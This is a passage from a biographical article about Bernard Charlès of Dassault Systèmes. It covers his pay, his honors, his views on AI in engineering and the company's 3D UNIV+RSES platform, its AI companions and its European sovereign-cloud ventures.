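Proxinvest attributed his total to "a very generous allocation of free shares". A company promises such shares to an executive at no charge and delivers them some years later, usually if he stays and the business meets certain targets. They made up most of his pay. For 2018, Le Revenu's *Salaires des dirigeants du CAC40* (2019) gives €1.39 million in salary, €1.51 million in bonus and €19.95 million in shares. If his salary and bonus were similar the year before, shares accounted for nearly €22 million of the €24.6 million.

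That is an estimate, and the two sources calculate his pay differently. Le Revenu reports that his pay rose by 45% in 2018, to €22.9 million, which would put his 2017 pay at just under €16 million.

His later packages were much larger. The board granted him 1.5 million shares, adjusted for a share split, each year from 2021 to 2023. The values below are the company's accounting estimates at the time of each grant.

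| Year | Salary, bonus, fees and benefits | Shares granted | Total | Multiple of average employee pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | €3.1 million | €40.8 million | €43.9 million | 390 |
| 2022 | €3.2 million | €29.9 million | €33.1 million | 291 |
| 2023 | €3.1 million | €43.8 million | €46.9 million | 384 |
| 2025, as executive chairman | €2.1 million | none | €2.1 million | 19 |

The board defends Charlès's share grants on the grounds that he had no stake in the company before its 1996 listing, although he went on to lead it for decades. It says the grants, completed in 2023, were meant to gradually give him a holding comparable to those of founders and other leaders in the technology industry. At the end of 2025 he owned 25.4 million shares, about 1.9% of the company, then worth roughly €600 million.

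This is a fair argument for giving him a stake, but it doesn't show how large the stake should be. Founders usually get their shares by risking money or a career on a company that may fail. Edelstenne did so in 1981, whereas Charlès received his shares when the company was already established.

Proxinvest's wider complaint was that many executives' pay was out of line with both shareholders' returns and employees' wages. Charlès could defend his pay on returns at the time, because the shares rose 17% in 2018, but that defense later became harder to make. To receive every share in his 2022 grant, he needed adjusted earnings per share to grow by 27% over three years. They grew by 36%, and he received all 1.5 million shares in May 2025. But the share price fell by 36% between the end of 2021 and the end of 2024.

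Shareholders nevertheless approved his 2024 pay with 91.6% of the vote at the 2025 annual meeting. If the family held its 53% of the votes at the time and backed the resolution, support was lower among other shareholders, with at least one in six of their votes cast against it.

The company made some changes after talks with investors and their advisers. It wrote the performance conditions for share grants into the resolutions that shareholders vote on, added environmental and social targets, and published more about whether executives had met their goals. In 2025, after Daloz had become chief executive, it introduced a clawback, which lets the board cancel part of the chief executive's bonus or unvested shares if fraud or a serious error forces the company to correct its accounts.

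Charlès received no new share grants after 2023. The board set his pay at €291,667 for his last seven weeks as executive chairman, and his terms included no severance payment. The 1.5 million shares from his 2023 grant were still due in 2026, because the board judged that he had met the conditions by the end of 2025.

### Honors

The US National Academy of Engineering elected Charlès a foreign member in 2017, citing his leadership in providing major software tools for simulation-based engineering. This is probably his most telling professional honor, since the academy's members elect new ones. He also belongs to the French Academy of Technologies.

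France made him an officer of the Legion of Honor, its highest national order, in 2012 and a commander in 2021. Commander is the third of the order's five levels. The promotion must have come in May 2021 or later that year, because Dassault Systèmes (2021) still called him an officer in a biography from that May. The company's 2024 biography lists him as a commander.

Harvard Business Review ranked him 13th among the world's best-performing chief executives in 2017. The magazine compared the heads of large listed companies over their whole time in office, mainly on shareholder returns and growth in market value. It gave less weight to ratings of social and environmental conduct.

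That method favored Charlès, who had become chief executive before the company was listed. By the end of 2001, the shares had gained 500% since their first day of trading. A later cut-off would have made his record look worse, because the shares lost 54% between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025. Most of that fall, however, came after Daloz became chief executive.

Dassault Systèmes ranked first in the 2018 Global 100, Corporate Knights magazine's list of the world's most sustainable corporations. Biographies of Charlès sometimes include this company award.

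### Outside posts

Charlès was an independent director of the drug maker Sanofi. He had left by March 2026, when the company listed the seat among those he had given up in the previous five years. In 2015 he created La Fondation Dassault Systèmes, the company's charitable foundation, and later became its honorary chairman.

Also in 2015, he took his most political post, as joint head of the Alliance Industrie du Futur. The alliance brings together technology companies, trade associations and universities to promote the French government's programme for digitising factories. Daloz later followed him there too, and is now an honorary co-chairman.

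## What has he said about AI, industry and Europe?

Charlès thinks a manufacturer depends above all on what its people know how to do, and much of what he says about AI starts from that view. He and the French philosopher Pierre Musso wrote a book on the theme, *The Industry Renaissance*. Candriam (2025), an asset manager, describes it in a biography of Charlès for an investor seminar as a discussion of how virtual worlds can "sustainably transform industry". The biography gives no publisher or year, so the book can only be dated to June 2025 or earlier. ENS Paris-Saclay Alumni calls it *The Renaissance of Industry*, presumably a second translation of the same French title.

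### A second Renaissance

Charlès made the argument under his own name in *Industry Renaissance*, a Dassault Systèmes web page. He predicts that the firms that change their industries will be those that build up knowledge and know-how and train their staff in both, rather than those with "the most automated production systems". Knowledge here means theory, such as the contents of a welding textbook. Know-how means the ability to apply it, such as knowing the order of welds that stops a particular car door from warping.

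He signed as executive chairman, so the signature dates from 2024 or later. Dassault Systèmes (2022) had already used almost the same sentence in an unsigned manifesto with a 2020 copyright. He expressed his belief that an industrial revolution was under way even earlier, in the talk behind *Le 3D une révolution du management* (Charlès and Paris, 2004).

Musso uses "industry" to mean far more than manufacturing. In *Industry as a way of seeing the world*, an interview on Dassault Systèmes' site, he derives the word from Latin roots for "inside" and "build", and takes it to mean projecting an inner idea outwards. On this view, Gutenberg was an industrialist, and Europe had its first industrial revolution in the thirteenth century, with water mills. The manifesto defines industry more plainly, as a process of creating value for society. Charlès wrote a book with Musso, so he presumably accepts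 something close to this.

Such a broad definition suits a software company, because if industry is mainly about imagining and modelling things, the firm that sells the modelling tools is central to it. Musso counts Dassault Systèmes among the main actors of the current revolution.

Charlès also overstates the contrast between know-how and automation. One of the company's examples is Yellow River Engineering Consulting, a Chinese firm that writes its engineers' knowledge into templates to keep it when they leave. But a template that lets a newcomer repeat an expert's design is a form of automation. It helps the firm and the newcomer but may make the expert easier to replace.

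### AI proposals and physical checks

On 4 February 2025, Dassault Systèmes (2025) announced 3D UNIV+RSES (read "universes"), the seventh generation of its products, which applies these ideas to AI. Daloz credited Charlès and the strategy and research teams with three years of work on it. The announcement is hard to follow, describing "a new class of representation of the world" and a coming "Generative Economy" in which intellectual property will serve as a currency.

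Dassault Systèmes wants to combine virtual twins, simulation and AI models on its 3DEXPERIENCE platform. The twin holds the product's shape, its materials and the physical laws that govern it. Measurements from real products show whether the twin is accurate. An AI model trained on earlier designs proposes a new one, and a simulation calculates how it would behave. Its *Corporate Report 2024* calls the scientific part "representation" and the data part "observation".

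The simulation matters because a generative model works from patterns in its training data, and nothing in those patterns forces its answer to obey mechanics. Suppose a carmaker needs a flat steel arm, 40 mm wide, to hold a load of 500 newtons (about 50 kg) at a distance of 60 mm from its bolts. The AI proposes a thickness of 3 mm, because many similar-looking arms in the archive were that thin. A simulation makes no use of the archive. It starts from the load, which produces a bending moment of 500 × 60 = 30,000 newton-millimetres, and calculates the stress at the surface of the arm:

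stress = 6 × moment ÷ (width × thickness²) = 6 × 30,000 ÷ (40 × 3²) = 500 megapascals

Ordinary structural steel begins to bend permanently at around 250 megapascals, so the engineer rejects the arm. At 5 mm the stress falls to 180 megapascals and the arm passes. Real parts have awkward shapes that need the finite element method instead of one formula, but the principle is the same. A bad part can still pass if somebody enters the wrong load or forgets that the arm will vibrate.

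Daloz made a similar argument to analysts in June 2025, according to CIMdata's *Realizing the Generative Future* (2025), a commentary on research that Dassault Systèmes partly funded. He suggested that basing twins on science would limit hallucinations, the confident false answers that generative AI sometimes produces.

The company demonstrated a version of this in Houston in February 2026. *3DXW26 Day 1 recap* (Ball, 2026), the company's own account, describes how Manish Kumar, the head of SolidWorks, used an AI assistant called LEO to turn a drawing into a sketch, and the sketch into a 3D model with adjustable dimensions. The software then predicted how the part would perform.

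For that last step Kumar used a surrogate model. His team had created many similar parts, varied them systematically and trained a model on the results to estimate the performance of a new one. Kumar called this "a physically accurate simulation", which overstates it. A surrogate is fast because it replaces a long calculation with a learned estimate, and it should work well for parts much like those it was trained on. For an unusual shape, both the AI-generated design and its estimated performance would be guesses, so I would want the full simulation before anybody made the part.

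### The "gold mine"

Charlès's statement in the February 2025 announcement was mostly about protection. He said longtime clients were "expecting us to protect their 'gold mine' of virtual assets", and he wanted Dassault Systèmes to become their "most trusted partner".

The worry is that an AI model could reveal one customer's knowledge to a competitor. A model for engineers needs old designs to learn from, and a firm's old designs reflect what it learned from failed prototypes. Volkswagen and Renault are both Dassault Systèmes customers, according to CIMdata. If the company trained a single model on both archives, a Renault engineer who asked for a lighter door hinge might get an answer based partly on Volkswagen's tests. This could happen without anyone copying a file, and Volkswagen might never find out.

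A supplier can avoid this by training a separate model for each customer, or by keeping customers' designs out of a shared model. The 2025 announcement promised to train AI "while protecting customers' IP" but did not explain how. A year later Morgan Zimmermann, who runs the 3DEXPERIENCE brand, told users in Houston that their computers lacked the power to extract knowledge from their designs. He said the platform would do it and keep everyone else out.

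That answers who can open the designs, but not what a shared model may learn from them. CIMdata adds that the company plans to use its know-how from more than forty years of supporting leading customers. That know-how need not include anyone's files, but a cautious customer would want the contract to distinguish between the two.

Charlès had a commercial interest here as chairman and a large shareholder, because the more clients value their old designs, the more they will pay for a safe place to keep and use them. But the danger is real, and a supplier that let one client's secrets reach another would soon lose both clients.

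### "You spoke loudly"

Many of the first people to hear about 3D UNIV+RSES couldn't tell what they were meant to do with it. ABI Research (2025), a technology analysis firm that attended the launch conference, called it "an ethereal concept" and complained of a "distinct lack of product demos or beta tests". It thought the idea viable in theory, but the company was proposing to combine generative AI, digital twins and virtual-reality headsets, all of which were still unproven in manufacturing. ABI Research would have preferred to see a large manufacturer test an early version, and judged that making the concept the centrepiece of a three-day conference "may have been an overstep".

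The evidence for what ordinary users thought comes from the company, which had little reason to exaggerate the trouble. Ball writes that the announcement "was met with confusion" and that Daloz admitted this in Houston. Daloz told the audience, "Last year, you spoke loudly," and said the company had listened and fixed things. Zimmermann acknowledged a more practical complaint, that the software was slowing users down, and presented a simpler menu and a faster update process.

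The main answer was a set of three "virtual companions", AI assistants that work inside the platform. AURA organizes knowledge and context, LEO does engineering and MARIE covers the sciences. ABI Research welcomed AURA in 2025 as a tangible first step. Its release was planned for that July, but it was still a laboratory demonstration when CIMdata saw it in June. CIMdata found the work impressive but could not tell whether AURA could explain its answers, and Dassault Systèmes had not decided how to charge for such assistants. In July 2026, Dassault Systèmes (2026) announced that all three were available on the platform.

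The company turned part of the concept into products about seventeen months after announcing it. One of the Houston demonstrations was less convincing. Daloz asked all three companions what material to use for the wing of an e-foil, a motorized surfboard that rises above the water, and argued that innovation comes from confronting different points of view. All three answers included carbon fibre, which may well be the best material, but this made the demonstration a poor example of differing views.

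Charlès defended the project when he resigned in February 2026. He said in the statement from Dassault Systèmes that Gen7 was "now well defined and architected".

### AI and people at work

In the 2026 alumni profile, Charlès calls AI "simply a technology" and describes it as a language that serves human imagination. He tells students that it gives them a chance to "create new narratives for humanity" in health care, energy and housing. He also expects future achievements to come from cooperation between people and "intelligent machines", with people at the centre and "intuition and the heart" guiding hand and mind.

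These remarks are slightly at odds. An engineer doesn't usually cooperate with a tool, and the company sells its companions as software that can reason with engineers and challenge them. Charlès probably means that people should choose the aim and answer for the result, however much the machine contributes. This principle would matter most when the engineer's intuition and the machine's calculation disagree, but he doesn't say what should happen then.

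Charlès recalls that his professors at Cachan demanded "absolute clarity and precision of language", and says the skill matters more than ever in the age of AI. If an engineer asks an AI system for "a light, strong arm", thousands of parts could fit the description. Stating the load, the material, the space available and the number of years the arm must last gives the system specific requirements to work from, and gives the engineer a way to check the answer.

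His co-author, Musso, has been blunter about jobs. He said in the company's interview that the most repetitive tasks, often those of the least skilled, would disappear: "So jobs will go." He expected new activities to appear and called for massive investment in training. Daloz told the engineers in the Houston audience that AI was there to amplify their work and not to replace them. That message suited both the engineers and the company, which sells them software.

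Charlès gives the most detail about work when he discusses women in engineering. He says he introduced guaranteed pay rises after maternity leave, absolute job protection and an on-site childcare centre because equality needs "the right infrastructure". He also links this commitment to O'gur, a questionnaire app launched in 2025 to encourage young women to choose careers in technology.

Dassault Systèmes signed the AI Pact, a voluntary European Commission scheme that helps firms prepare for the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to adopt a strategy for governing their use of AI, map the systems they deploy in high-risk sectors and train their staff. Daloz spoke for the company when it signed. The economic affairs committee of the French Sénat held a hearing with Charlès on 27 November 2024, where AI regulation may have come up. No statement by Charlès on AI regulation or the dangers of advanced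 AI has come to light, so his views on them are unknown.

### Europe and the sovereign cloud

As he approaches seventy, Charlès hopes to contribute to Europe's industrial renewal, which he calls "a wonderful human adventure". In the alumni profile, he sees himself as a mentor, "a little like Robert De Niro in *The Intern*". He wants Europe to make products that society truly needs, but doesn't say which products or who should pay for the renewal.

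He had a more official role in such a project in 2015, as joint head of the Alliance Industrie du Futur. According to a company release in AECCafe's *Dassault Systèmes Co-Leads the French Government Project "Industry of the Future"*, Dassault Systèmes was to define the national program's digitization plan. As a leading seller of factory software, the company had the expertise but also stood to gain from the resulting orders.

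His clearest statements on European sovereignty concern cloud computing. A sovereign cloud keeps data with a domestic operator under domestic law, which makes it harder for a foreign government to demand access. Dassault Systèmes, which owns such an operator, OUTSCALE, joined three French partners in October 2022, including a subsidiary of the postal group La Poste, to create NumSpot, a cloud company for banks, hospitals and public bodies. Charlès said in the announcement (Dassault Systèmes, 2022) that "in a new geopolitical context" the alliance aimed to become "a digital pillar for citizens in Europe". NumSpot was to run on OUTSCALE's infrastructure, with all data operations in France.

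He returned to the subject when Dassault Aviation chose his company's cloud for defence work. In a statement on the website of Andea, a business partner, he described the two Dassault companies as "key actors in the emergence of a European sovereign cloud". He wanted to offer health care and public services the same security as defence. He signed the statement as chairman and chief executive, posts he held together only in 2023.

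Both times, Charlès was promoting something his company sold. His case is strongest for defence, since a firm that designs fighter aircraft has obvious reasons to keep its files out of foreign hands. Hospitals also hold sensitive data, but they have to weigh the extra protection against its price and the services larger American cloud providers offer.

Dassault Systèmes has since extended the business to AI. In November 2025, it made the enterprise chatbot and development tools of Mistral AI, a French AI company, available on OUTSCALE (Dassault Systèmes, 2025). It has also announced that it co-founded an alliance for European digital sovereignty with eleven other companies, including Airbus and Deutsche Telekom. In July 2026, OUTSCALE joined a consortium that is applying to build one of the EU's planned AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres (OUTSCALE, 2026).

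Dassault Systèmes also offers the same cloud outside Europe. La Lettre's *Dassault Systèmes secretly readies to enter China's industrial AI market* (2026) reported in October that the company would launch its first Asian "AI Factory" from Shanghai in 2027. The company hopes OUTSCALE will win over Chinese manufacturers who fear industrial espionage, much as Charlès's clients feared for their gold mine.
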